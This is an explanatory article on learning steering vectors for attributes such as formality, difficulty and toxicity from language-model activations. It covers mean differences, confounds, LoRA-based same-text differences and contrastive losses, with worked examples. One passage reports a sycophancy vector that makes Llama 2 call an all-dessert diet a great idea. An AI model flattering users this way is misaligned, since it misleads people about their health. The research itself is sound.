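# Learning Attribute Directions in Language Model Activations with Contrastive Losses

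## Hidden states, steering vectors and the problem of mixed-in content

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state as it generates text, to raise or lower some attribute of the output, such as formality, difficulty or toxicity. Steering is one of several ways to control a model after its main training. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify these methods by what they change: fine-tuning changes the model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations, the intermediate results it computes. Because steering doesn't change the weights, removing the vector restores the original model.

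Finding the right vector is the hard part. Most methods compare texts that have the attribute with texts that lack it, but the two sets nearly always differ in other ways too. One family of methods tries to avoid this problem by tuning copies of the model toward and away from the attribute and measuring how the tuning shifts the model's internal state. The tuning uses a contrastive loss, a training objective that makes examples of the same kind more similar inside the model and examples of different kinds less similar. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) built such a method and used it to control how formal, difficult and toxic a model's answers are.

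### Hidden states and layers

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a vector usually made up of thousands of numbers. The hidden state starts as an entry in a lookup table, and each layer of the model then revises it in turn. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model in this field, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

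Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the current token and the ones before it, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. Both parts work by addition:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) makes explicit. No layer overwrites this sum, although a later layer can add something that cancels an earlier term. The model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

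Causal-Steer measures and changes the MLP output, whereas many other methods use the running total. The layer adds the MLP output to the total, so adding a vector to that output adds the same vector to the total, which makes it easy to convert between the two when steering. Measurements of the two are less interchangeable, because the MLP output holds one layer's contribution while the total holds everything so far. Papers call both hidden states or activations.

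### What adding a vector does

Steering replaces the hidden state h of a token, at one or more chosen layers, with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A positive α raises the attribute, a negative α lowers it, and zero gives back the ordinary model. Usually the addition happens at every token the model generates. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that all later layers and all later tokens then compute from the shifted state. The effect also feeds on itself, because each token chosen under the shift becomes part of the text that the model goes on to continue.

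In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and applied it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model with the vector added at strength 2 called this a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar, calories and fat. The researchers found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they kept to a narrow range.

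A single direction may not be enough to capture something as loose as sycophancy or formality. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions, and nobody has shown that it holds for every concept, layer or model. Steering needs only the weaker claim that Ostermann and colleagues rely on, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice.

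### The mean difference

The standard way to find v is to average the hidden states of texts that have the attribute and subtract the average for texts that do not. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls this the most established method. With n₊ texts x⁺ that have the attribute and n₋ texts x⁻ that lack it, the mean difference at a given layer is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, computes a steering vector from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. They record the hidden state at the answer letter in both versions and average the differences over all the questions.

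Despite its name, contrastive activation addition has no contrastive loss and trains nothing. "Contrastive" refers to the paired examples. The method runs the unchanged model forward over these examples and subtracts the resulting activations. This took under five minutes on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the same model on 1,000 examples.

The mean difference also has a theoretical justification. Im and Li consider pairs of hidden states, one negative and one positive, and show that adding the mean of the differences to every negative brings the negatives closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This is because a mean minimises squared error. The vector is optimal only for turning those particular negatives into those particular positives, so if the positives also happen to be about law, it will partly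 shift hidden states towards law.

### A formality vector with some law in it

A small example shows how much. It needs a measure of how far two vectors agree in direction, and the usual one is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

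Now suppose that hidden states have only two axes. The first is formality, at +1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones. The second is topic, at +1 for law and −1 for sport. A formal text about law sits at (1, 1) and an informal text about sport at (−1, −1). A perfect formality vector would point straight along the first axis. But formal writing leans toward law, so let 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal texts be about law. Then:

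formal average = (1, 0.8 − 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

informal average = (−1, 0.2 − 0.8) = (−1, −0.6)

mean difference = (2, 1.2)

The cosine between this vector and the formality axis is 2/√(2² + 1.2²), or 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of 31 degrees. Even with a cosine this high, the vector still changes a text's topic noticeably. Adding the whole vector to the informal sports text at (−1, −1) moves it to (1, 0.2), which is fully formal, as intended, but also slightly nearer to law than to sport.

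Adding more texts in the same proportions does not help, because the error comes from the make-up of the two sets rather than from chance. If a share p of the formal texts and a share q of the informal texts are about law, the mean difference is (2, 2(p − q)). The error also depends on the scale of the axes. If topic took the values ±3 instead of ±1, the same 80/20 split would give (2, 3.6). The cosine with formality would fall to 0.49, and the "formality vector" would point more along topic than along formality.

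Topic is a confound in this example, a feature that differs along with the attribute in the training examples. Text length and formatting are other common confounds. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same failure in a real model. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, sorted the instructions into five topic groups and drew about 90% of the examples from one group. Their vector, which is similar to the mean difference, was the average for the target concept minus the average of all the concept averages. Its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, a loss of 46%. When they used the known topic labels to subtract the topic component from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. This shows that the topic component had caused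 the loss and that the skewed examples still held a usable signal for the concept.

Skews milder than 90% occur naturally. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, ran a formality classifier over 40 million sentences from the question forum Yahoo Answers. By their counts, two sections, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, supply about 35% of the informal sentences and 16% of the formal ones. A mean difference over a random sample of the forum would point toward formality and also somewhat away from those topics.

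### Parallel corpora and what they cost

The classic remedy is a parallel corpus, a collection of text pairs that share the same content but differ in the attribute. For example, Rao and Tetreault's corpus pairs the informal "Gotta see both sides of the story" with the formal "You have to consider both sides of the story."

In the two-axis example, both members of a pair share a topic value t, so their difference is (1, t) − (−1, t) = (2, 0). The topic drops out of every pair, even if 80% of the pairs are about law, and the average has a cosine of exactly 1 with the formality axis. Collecting equal shares of law in both sets would give the same result without pairs, because it makes p − q zero, but this only works for confounds that somebody has thought of and labelled. Pairing cancels whatever the two texts share, including confounds nobody has identified. Panickssery and colleagues put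 the same question in both halves of each pair for this reason.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to pair because only the answer letter changes, but for an attribute of style, somebody has to rewrite the whole text. Rao and Tetreault sampled 53,000 informal sentences from each of the two forum sections and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a formal version of each. Four experts reviewed the rewrites and rejected poor ones. For the development and test sentences, the researchers recruited 85 workers with a clean record and collected several rewrites of each sentence. This work produced about 110,000 pairs of short English sentences for a single attribute. The formal versions are still slightly longer, averaging 12.56 words against 11.93 for the informal originals, so a small difference in length remains mixed in with formality.

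Each new attribute needs its own parallel corpus, and few exist. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, count only a handful of domains with parallel data, among them Shakespearean English, formality, biblical prose, medical text for experts and laypeople, and detoxification. A language model can now write the second half of each pair for very little money, so cost is a weaker objection to building new corpora. However, Liu and Koehn object that a model trained on such rewrites picks up the stylistic habits of the model that wrote them. These habits would be another confound for a steering vector, since they would appear on one side of every pair.

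For some attributes, parallel texts cannot match exactly in content, however much money is spent on them. An expert's answer to a physics question and a beginner's answer must differ somewhat in content, because much of the difficulty lies in the content. Wang and colleagues make conceptual difficulty their main test partly because parallel texts for it are expensive and rarely available, and imperfect pairs leave content mixed into the difference. They derive their difficulty vector from a set of questions and answers graded by level. Their formality and toxicity data come from parallel corpora, although the method does not require them.

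### Comparing two models on one text

One can also compare two models on the same text, instead of matching two texts. The second model comes from fine-tuning, which changes a trained model's weights by training it further on new examples.

Causal-Steer uses a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a small addition to it:

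W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than either d or k. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the rank Causal-Steer uses, B and A together have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and removing BA later recovers the base model.

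The method uses this on-off switch to run the same text through the model twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first gives the same-text difference. For example, if a formal sports text sits at (1, −1) in the base model and at (1.5, −1) in the tuned one, the difference is (0.5, 0). This cancels the text's own topic without a partner text. However, the subtraction removes only what the text itself contributes. If tuning has also shifted hidden states toward law, so that the text now sits at (1.5, −0.7), the difference is (0.5, 0.3), which again mixes topic with formality. Whether the difference isolates formality therefore depends heavily on the tuning method and the training examples.

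Wang and colleagues use LoRA to tune two copies of one model with an InfoNCE contrastive loss, one toward formal text and one toward informal text. They run example texts through each tuned copy and the base model, and average the MLP output over the response tokens. For each text, they subtract the base model's average from the tuned copy's. They reverse the sign of the differences from the informal copy, so that all of them point toward formality, and combine them into one vector for each layer. To steer, they scale this vector to length one, multiply it by α and add it to the MLP output of the chosen layers at every token the model generates. The base model generates this text with its original weights, without the tuned copies.

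## The contrastive loss and how it tunes the two models

The formal and informal copies of the model start out identical, so the steering vector depends on how training changes each one. Causal-Steer trains them partly with InfoNCE, a loss that compares hidden states in small groups. Each group has a reference example called the anchor, a positive that the loss pulls toward the anchor, and one or more negatives that it pushes away from the anchor. For the formal copy, the anchor and the positive are two formal texts and the negatives are informal ones.

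### InfoNCE term by term

Let s₊ be the similarity between the hidden states of the anchor and the positive, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the similarities between the anchor and each negative. The loss for one group is

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

The sum runs over the negatives, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that researchers usually choose before training. Each candidate's score, exp(s/τ), grows with its similarity s to the anchor. The fraction, P₊, is the positive's share of the total score and behaves like the probability of picking the positive out of the group. The loss is zero when P₊ is 1 and grows without limit as P₊ approaches zero. If there are two negatives and all three candidates are equally similar to the anchor, P₊ is 1/3 and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10.

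The original 2018 InfoNCE loss was defined somewhat differently. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains that researchers now usually use the name for the version above, with a temperature and with every vector scaled to length one. With that scaling, the similarity is the cosine. Wang and colleagues do not define "sim" in their formula, so the examples here assume the usual cosine similarity.

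Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor and two negatives each have a cosine of 0.6. At temperature 0.1, the positive's score is exp(8) = 2,981 and each negative's is exp(6) = 403. Then P₊ = 2,981/3,788 = 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. At temperature 1, the scores are 2.23 and 1.82, so P₊ drops to 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so losses from runs at different temperatures are not comparable.

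Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₊/τ) gives a more revealing form:

L = log [ 1 + Σₖ exp((sₖ − s₊)/τ) ]

The loss depends only on the gaps between the positive's cosine with the anchor and the negatives' cosines, divided by the temperature. A gap of 0.2 at temperature 0.1 therefore has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 2 at temperature 1. Since cosines run from −1 to 1, a gap of 2 is the largest possible. With two negatives at temperature 1, the loss can't fall below 0.24, which it reaches only when the positive points the same way as the anchor and both negatives point the opposite way. At a low temperature, a modest separation gives the same loss, and by then most of the pressure to separate the texts further is gone.

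The loss also increases with the number of negatives, because the positive is compared against more of them. At temperature 0.1, going from two negatives at 0.6 to eight increases the loss from 0.24 to 0.73.

### How hard the loss pushes on each example

Training lowers the loss by small changes to the adapter's weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to a similarity gives the strength of the pressure on that similarity. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, work these derivatives out:

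∂L/∂s₊ = −(1/τ) Σₖ Pₖ

∂L/∂sₖ = Pₖ/τ

Pₖ is negative k's share of the total score. The minus sign means that raising s₊ lowers the loss, so training pulls the positive closer. Training also pushes each negative away in proportion to its share. The pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. The pull and the pushes all shrink toward zero as the positive's share approaches 1.

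The next table applies the formulas to the example, and then to a harder version in which one negative has moved up to 0.75.

| Temperature | Positive | Negatives | Loss | Pull on the positive | Push on each negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 2.13 | 1.07 and 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.31 and 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 4.26 | 3.48 and 0.78 |
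| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.34 and 0.30 |

At temperature 0.1, the loss pushes the negative at 0.75 away about 4.5 times as strongly as the one at 0.6. The ratio is exp((0.75 − 0.6)/0.1) = exp(1.5), which does not depend on the positive's cosine. At temperature 1, the ratio is only 1.16. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on hard negatives, which are the negatives close to the anchor. For a formal anchor about law, a hard negative might well be an informal text about law, since the two share a topic.

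The same calculation also shows which way a hidden state moves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced an image-training method called SimCLR, gives the gradient for the anchor's own vector. For vectors of length one, with v₊ for the positive and vₖ for negative k, training pushes the anchor along

(1/τ) Σₖ Pₖ (v₊ − vₖ)

The push on the anchor is a weighted difference between the positive and the negatives, so it is similar to the mean difference. If the positive is about law and the negatives are about sport, the push points partly toward law. But the same adapter weights apply to every text, so pushes that vary from group to group tend to cancel over training, while pushes that recur add up. Which pushes recur depends on how the researchers choose the examples.

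### Choosing a temperature

Wang and Liu examine both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss pushes away only the negative closest to the anchor, and only if that negative is closer than the positive. Image models trained on this limiting form learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows very large, the loss pushes every negative equally, regardless of its similarity to the anchor. Models trained that way did learn, but they performed clearly worse than models trained with ordinary InfoNCE. They caught up when Wang and Liu applied the push only to the hardest negatives, which suggests that much of InfoNCE's performance comes from its focus on hard negatives.

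A low temperature also has a drawback. Wang and Liu studied training without labels, where the negatives for a picture of a dog are all the other pictures, including other dogs. The other dogs are the hardest negatives, so a low temperature drives apart images that should stay together. In their plots of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, a temperature of 0.07 spreads the images fairly evenly, whereas 0.2 leaves them in visible clusters. Causal-Steer avoids this form of the problem because its formal texts are already identified, so none of them serves as a negative for a formal anchor.

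In the SimCLR experiments, researchers trained image models at several temperatures, then tested how well a linear classifier could sort ImageNet images using each model's output. Accuracy was 59.7% at temperature 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. Without scaling the vectors to length one, it was about 57% at the temperatures they tried. These models learned from scratch with thousands of negatives per anchor, so 0.1 may not be the best value for an adapter on a language model that already works. Still, the temperature is worth reporting because changing it alone shifted accuracy by as much as six points.

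### The triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss

Older work often used the triplet loss, which compares an anchor with one positive and one negative. *FaceNet* (2015) trained a face recognition system with it, so that two photographs of one person would end up closer together than photographs of different people. For vectors a, p and n of length one, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m)

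where m is the margin, the amount by which the negative must be farther away than the positive. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the same loss in cosines is max(0, 2(s₋ − s₊) + m), with s₋ for the negative.

The triplet loss pushes a negative away with a fixed strength or not at all. With a margin of 0.3 and a positive at similarity 0.8, a negative at 0.6 gives 2(0.6 − 0.8) + 0.3 = −0.1, so the loss is zero and the example contributes nothing to training. A negative at 0.75 gives a loss of 0.2 and is pushed exactly as hard as one at 0.79. InfoNCE instead pushes more similar negatives harder, and the push never quite reaches zero.

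Triplets that already satisfy the margin contribute nothing to training, so *FaceNet* stresses the need to select hard ones. The SimCLR experiments compared the losses with vectors scaled to length one and each loss tuned separately. The margin loss reached 50.9% on the ImageNet test, or 57.5% when fairly hard negatives were selected, while InfoNCE reached 63.9%. Wang and Liu describe how InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with a margin of zero as its temperature approaches zero.

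The supervised contrastive loss goes the other way and uses many positives at once. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use class labels to treat every example of the anchor's class as a positive. For an anchor with a set of positives of size |P|, their preferred loss is

L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(sₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ) ]

The outer sum runs over the positives, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the other examples, both positive and negative. A variant that averages the positives inside the logarithm looks almost the same but reached only 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for this loss.

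When the denominator includes several positives, the loss can push some of them away from the anchor. The gradient with respect to each positive's similarity is (Pₚ − 1/|P|)/τ, so the loss pulls a positive closer if its share Pₚ of the total score is below 1/|P| and pushes it away if its share is above that. If we add a second positive at 0.7 to the example with two negatives at 0.6 and keep the temperature at 0.1, the positive at 0.7 gets a pull of 2.75. The one at 0.8 gets a push away of 1.10, because it already holds 61% of the total score and 1/|P| is 50%. The loss therefore tends to make the positives equally similar to the anchor.

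Causal-Steer uses labels to choose positives, as in the supervised loss, but has only one positive per anchor, as in ordinary InfoNCE. Other formal texts do not appear in the denominator, so the loss only pulls a formal positive closer to its anchor.

### What the loss leaves open

All the versions of InfoNCE above depend on the hidden states only through the cosines between them. Many arrangements of hidden states have the same cosines, and therefore the same loss.

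Rotation is the clearest case. Turning every hidden state in the same way replaces each vector h with Rh, where R is a matrix with RᵀR = I. For any two vectors u and v,

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v

Lengths also stay the same, so the cosines, and therefore the loss, don't change. In the two-axis example of formality and topic, suppose training has put all formal texts at (1, 0) and all informal texts at (−1, 0). A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The groups are just as far apart, but they now differ along the axis that the base model uses for topic. A half turn puts formal texts where informal texts were, and the loss is again unchanged. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, there are about 8.4 million independent ways to rotate.

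Wang and Liu similarly point out that the loss stays the same if two images trade places, each along with its altered copies, even when the new arrangement makes much less sense.

The same result holds in theory under idealised conditions. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) study data produced by a set of hidden factors and a generalised version of the loss that allows some factors to vary more than others between anchor and positive. They prove that a model with the lowest possible loss recovers the factors, but only up to rotations and reflections among factors that vary equally. They consider this ambiguity harmless because using the model for a task involves training at least one linear layer on top of it, which can undo the rotation.

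Steering has no such layer. The base model's later layers keep their original weights, so the way they process each direction is fixed. A rotated formality vector would still separate formal from informal texts in the tuned copy, but it would change something other than formality in the base model's output.

Cosines leave another ambiguity that matters for the same-text difference. Take a formal law text at (1, 1) as the anchor, a formal sports text at (1, −1) as the positive, and informal texts about law and sport at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the negatives. The positive's cosine is 0 and the negatives' cosines are 0 and −1, which gives a loss of 0.86 at temperature 1. Training can improve on this in at least two ways:

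- Double the formality values, so that the formal law text moves to (2, 1).
- Halve the topic values, so that the formal law text moves to (1, 0.5).

Either change raises the positive's cosine to 0.6, lowers the first negative's to −0.6, and reduces the loss to 0.41. But the two changes give different same-text differences for the law text. Doubling formality gives (1, 0), which points exactly along the formality direction, while halving topic gives (0, −0.5), which has no formality component.

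Halving topic also gives the formal sports text a difference of (0, 0.5). With equal numbers of law and sports texts, these topic differences cancel in the average. If 80% of the formal texts are about law, the average along the topic axis is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the vector points away from law. Wang and colleagues argue that their loss forces the model to suppress content and so learn a pure representation of style. In this example, suppressing content makes the tuned copy's hidden states purer but puts content into the difference between the tuned copy and the base model.

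### Training the formal and informal copies

The rest of the training objective has to settle what the contrastive loss leaves open. Wang and colleagues present the contrastive loss as the guide for the adapter's training, but an appendix gives it a weight of only 0.05. They do not write out the full objective. For a variant trained on only one kind of text, they drop the contrastive loss and tune the adapter "with the standard supervised objective", which suggests that the usual training combines the two:

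total loss = supervised loss + 0.05 × contrastive loss

The standard supervised objective for a language model is to predict each next token of the training text. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | the question and the earlier tokens)

Suppose the next word in a formal answer is "obtain", but the base model gives it a probability of 10% and gives "get" a higher one. The loss on "obtain" is −log 0.1 = 2.30, and raising its probability to 20% lowers the loss to 1.61. To raise the probability, the adapter has to shift the hidden state in a direction that the later layers turn into "obtain", which a random rotation would almost never do. The supervised loss therefore connects the shift to what the model writes. This connection is slightly weakened because the adapter can also change the later layers, whereas steering uses the original ones.

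The starting point also helps, because the hidden states begin in the base model's arrangement. Rotating them all together would not change the contrastive loss, so the loss neither pushes training toward such a rotation nor counteracts one that something else in training causes.

The supervised loss also determines which copy becomes formal, because it trains one copy to predict formal answers and the other to predict informal ones. The contrastive loss doesn't make either copy write in a particular style. For the formal adapter, it takes anchors and positives from formal text and negatives from informal text. Wang and colleagues give the formula only for this adapter, but they also train the informal adapter on informal text with a contrastive loss, presumably with the roles reversed. If so, both versions push formal and informal texts apart, and the only difference is that each draws together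 texts in its own adapter's style.

Next-token prediction improves whenever the adapter picks up anything predictable about the training texts, whether that is their formality, usual topics, length or layout. The contrastive loss can partly counteract this. When the anchor and positive differ in topic, for example, it pushes the adapter to emphasize what the formal texts share and the informal ones lack. How well this works depends on the examples in each group.

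A small weight makes sense for the contrastive loss. Alone, it would be lowest if every formal text had its hidden state at a single point and every informal text had its hidden state at the opposite point. The hidden states would then contain no information about the text's subject, and the model could no longer answer questions. The supervised loss heavily penalises this collapse because the model still has to predict the words of each answer. Wang and colleagues do not explain why they chose a weight of 0.05, but steering became only slightly weaker when they removed the contrastive loss.

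The other settings are ordinary for a LoRA adapter. The standard implementation multiplies the adapter's contribution by the scaling factor divided by the rank. Here these are 16 and 8, so the contribution is doubled. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is 1 × 10⁻⁴. Training makes two passes (epochs) through the data, with 8 examples at a time on each GPU and texts of up to 512 tokens. Dropout randomly switches off about 5% of the adapter's input during training to discourage memorisation. The PEFT software library automatically selects which weight matrices in the model get an adapter.

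The training run is short. To make the formality data, GPT-4.1 turned 16,000 sentence pairs into questions, each with a formal and an informal answer. Two passes through the 16,000 formal answers take 4,000 steps on one GPU, or 1,000 if the work is split across the four GPUs the researchers used.

### Settings that the paper does not report

Wang and colleagues do not report the temperature of the contrastive loss, the number of negatives per anchor or the layer whose hidden states enter the loss. Anyone repeating the training would have to look for these settings in the public code repository that the paper links to. The temperature of 0.2 in the appendix applies to the GPT model that scored the outputs, not the contrastive loss.

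The weight of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature τ, because every force in the InfoNCE gradient has a factor of 1/τ. Suppose that early in training, before the groups have separated, the positive and two negatives all have the same cosine with the anchor. The pull on the positive is then 2/(3τ), which is 0.67 at temperature 1 and 6.7 at temperature 0.1. Multiplying by the weight gives 0.03 and 0.33, so the same reported weight can correspond to a contrastive term ten times as strong. The difference shrinks later in training, because at a low temperature the forces fade as soon as the groups are moderately far apart.

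The number of negatives probably depends on how the researchers built their batches. SimCLR compared each anchor with thousands of images, and Khosla and colleagues report that contrastive losses generally work better with more negatives. If Causal-Steer takes its negatives from the same batch, and half of the 8 examples on each GPU are informal, each formal anchor has only four negatives. It may easily happen that none of the four resembles the anchor, and then there is no hard negative for a low temperature to emphasize. The formal adapter also has to process informal texts to get their hidden states, even though its supervised loss presumably covers only formal answers. The paper does not describe how a batch combines formal and informal texts.

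The contrastive loss affects only the adapter weights up to the layer where it is computed, because training signals travel backward from that layer toward the input. If it were computed on the hidden states of layer 20, only the supervised loss would train the adapter's weights above that layer. A contrastive loss on the last layer would affect all the adapter's weights. Wang and colleagues steer layers 18 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in their main test, so a contrastive loss at layer 20 would not affect the adapter's weights in layers 21 to 23.

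A contrastive loss can also erase information from the layer it is applied to while leaving much of it in the layer just below. SimCLR places a small extra network on top of the image model, computes the loss on that network's output, and discards the network after training. The loss trains the model to ignore whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A classifier still guessed the angle correctly 67.6% of the time from the layer just before the extra network, but only 25.6% of the time from the network's output, where chance is 25%. If language models behave the same way, a contrastive loss on the last layer in Causal-Steer could remove information about topic there but leave much of it in layers 18 to 23, where the method measures the difference between the tuned copy and the base model.

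## How anchors, positives and negatives decide what is learned

The InfoNCE loss falls whenever the anchor becomes more similar to the positive than to the negatives, so training can use any feature that the anchor and positive share and the negatives lack. With well-chosen examples, that feature is formality. If the formal texts are also longer, or about law, the adapter can also lower the loss by using length or topic.

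A simplified hidden state makes this rule precise. Suppose every text has a set of two-valued features (formal or informal, law or sport, long or short), and the hidden state stores each feature on its own axis. Score +1 when two texts agree on a feature and −1 when they differ. A feature's contribution d is its average score for anchor and positive, minus its average score for anchor and negative. If the positive always shares the feature with the anchor and the negative never does, d is 2. The average gap between the positive's cosine and a negative's cosine is then

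gap = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ, the weight of feature j, is the square of its size on its axis. Enlarging a feature widens the gap if its contribution is greater than the current gap, and narrows the gap if its contribution is smaller. Most features of a text have nothing to do with formality, so the gap starts close to zero. Early in training, it therefore pays to enlarge every feature with a clearly positive contribution, confounds included.

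### Four designs for formality

In the opening example, 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones are about law, and the rest are about sport. We also assume that 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones are long, whatever their topic. The anchor is a random formal text. The table gives each feature's contribution under four ways of choosing the other examples.

| Positive | Negative | Formality | Topic | Length |
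|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any formal text | Any informal text | 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Formal text on the other topic | Any informal text | 2 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Any formal text | Informal text on the anchor's topic | 2 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Formal text on the other topic | Informal text on the anchor's topic | 2 | −2 | 0.32 |

**Random positives and negatives.** Two random formal texts share a topic 68% of the time, while a formal and an informal text share one only 32% of the time. Topic therefore lowers the loss, and so does length. If formality, topic and length sit among 97 unrelated features, all of equal weight, the gap is 0.03, far below topic's contribution of 0.72. With the other weights fixed, formality would need about 55 times the weight of each other feature before increasing topic's weight stopped lowering the loss. A short training run may end well before formality reaches that level.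 The problem disappears if both sets contain the same share of legal texts, whatever that share is, because topic then contributes zero.

When the positive is on a different topic from the anchor, representing topic makes the two less similar, so training reduces the weight on topic. With more than two topics, however, training can still use a broader subject that the anchor and positive share. For example, a formal anchor about contract law might get a positive about tax accounting and a negative about football. The anchor and positive are both about professional matters and the negative is not, so representing that difference can lower the loss.

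**Negatives on the anchor's topic** close the loophole, since an informal text about contract law is also about a professional matter. Even if the positive shares the topic, topic can't separate it from the negative. Anything else that goes with formality within a single topic can still lower the loss. For example, the formal law texts might come from court rulings and the informal ones from a forum, in which case the layout of court rulings would lower it.

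**Both controls together.** The pressure against topic is now as strong as the pressure toward formality. Length still contributes 0.32, because nobody controlled it.

Strong pressure against topic can also harm steering. In the previous section's example, an adapter that halves the topic axis produces same-text differences that point away from law when most of the formal texts are about law. Random examples cause the opposite error, because they lead the adapter to enlarge the topic axis, which adds law to the vector. If half the texts used to measure the difference are about law and half are about sport, either error cancels in the average.

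### What the theory guarantees

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this rule. They assume that hidden factors generate each example, as an object's shape, position and colour generate a picture of it. Some factors, c, are identical in the anchor and the positive. The others, s, can change between the two. An encoder g, a network that turns each example x into a vector, is trained to minimise

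E‖g(x) − g(x⁺)‖² − H(g(x))

InfoNCE approaches an objective with two terms as the number of negatives grows, because the negatives push the outputs apart. The first term is the average squared distance between an anchor and its positive x⁺. The second is the entropy of the outputs, which measures how widely they spread.

The theorem states that an encoder at the minimum keeps all the information about c and none about s. If the output depended on a factor that changes within pairs, the anchor and positive would move apart. If it dropped part of c, the outputs would spread less widely than they could. The proof needs several assumptions:

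- The factors are continuous, and almost every combination of them can occur.
- A smooth, invertible function turns the factors into the example, so the example determines its factors.
- Each factor in s has some chance of changing between anchor and positive, and can take any value near its current one.
- The output has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors in c, and training reaches the best possible loss with unlimited data.

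Von Kügelgen and colleagues call c "content" and s "style" because in image training the two views usually show the same object with different colours or framing. These names are confusing when applied to formality, which is ordinarily considered part of a text's style. When the positive is another formal text on a different topic, formality is what the pair shares, so training recovers it as the "content" and discards the topic as the "style".

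In their experiments, what the encoder learned depended heavily on what else the pairs shared. They trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, then tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the object from the encoder's output. The classifier scored 0.42 when the two views in a pair differed only by colour distortion, 0.28 when they differed only by large crops, and 0.97 when they differed by both. Both views always showed the same object, but with only one alteration they also shared other features, such as the object's position or the background colour, and the encoder relied on those.

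In a simulation with five shared and five changing factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the shared factors almost perfectly from the encoder's output, as measured by R², the proportion of variation that a prediction explains. For the changing factors, R² was about 0.07 when they were independent of the shared factors, but 0.80 when they depended on them. This is compatible with the theorem, because an encoder that stores only the shared factors c still carries information about anything that depends on c. Similarly, if formal texts are mostly about law, even a pure formality signal predicts the topic fairly well. Being able to predict the topic from the hidden state therefore doesn't by itself prove that training mixed topic into it.

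The theorem doesn't cover Causal-Steer, for three reasons. Its labels take two values, so the shared factor is not continuous. Its negatives are always informal, so the loss never pushes formal texts away from each other. Its hidden states also have thousands of dimensions, but only one attribute is shared. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more dimensions than there were shared factors, it used the extra ones to encode changing factors.

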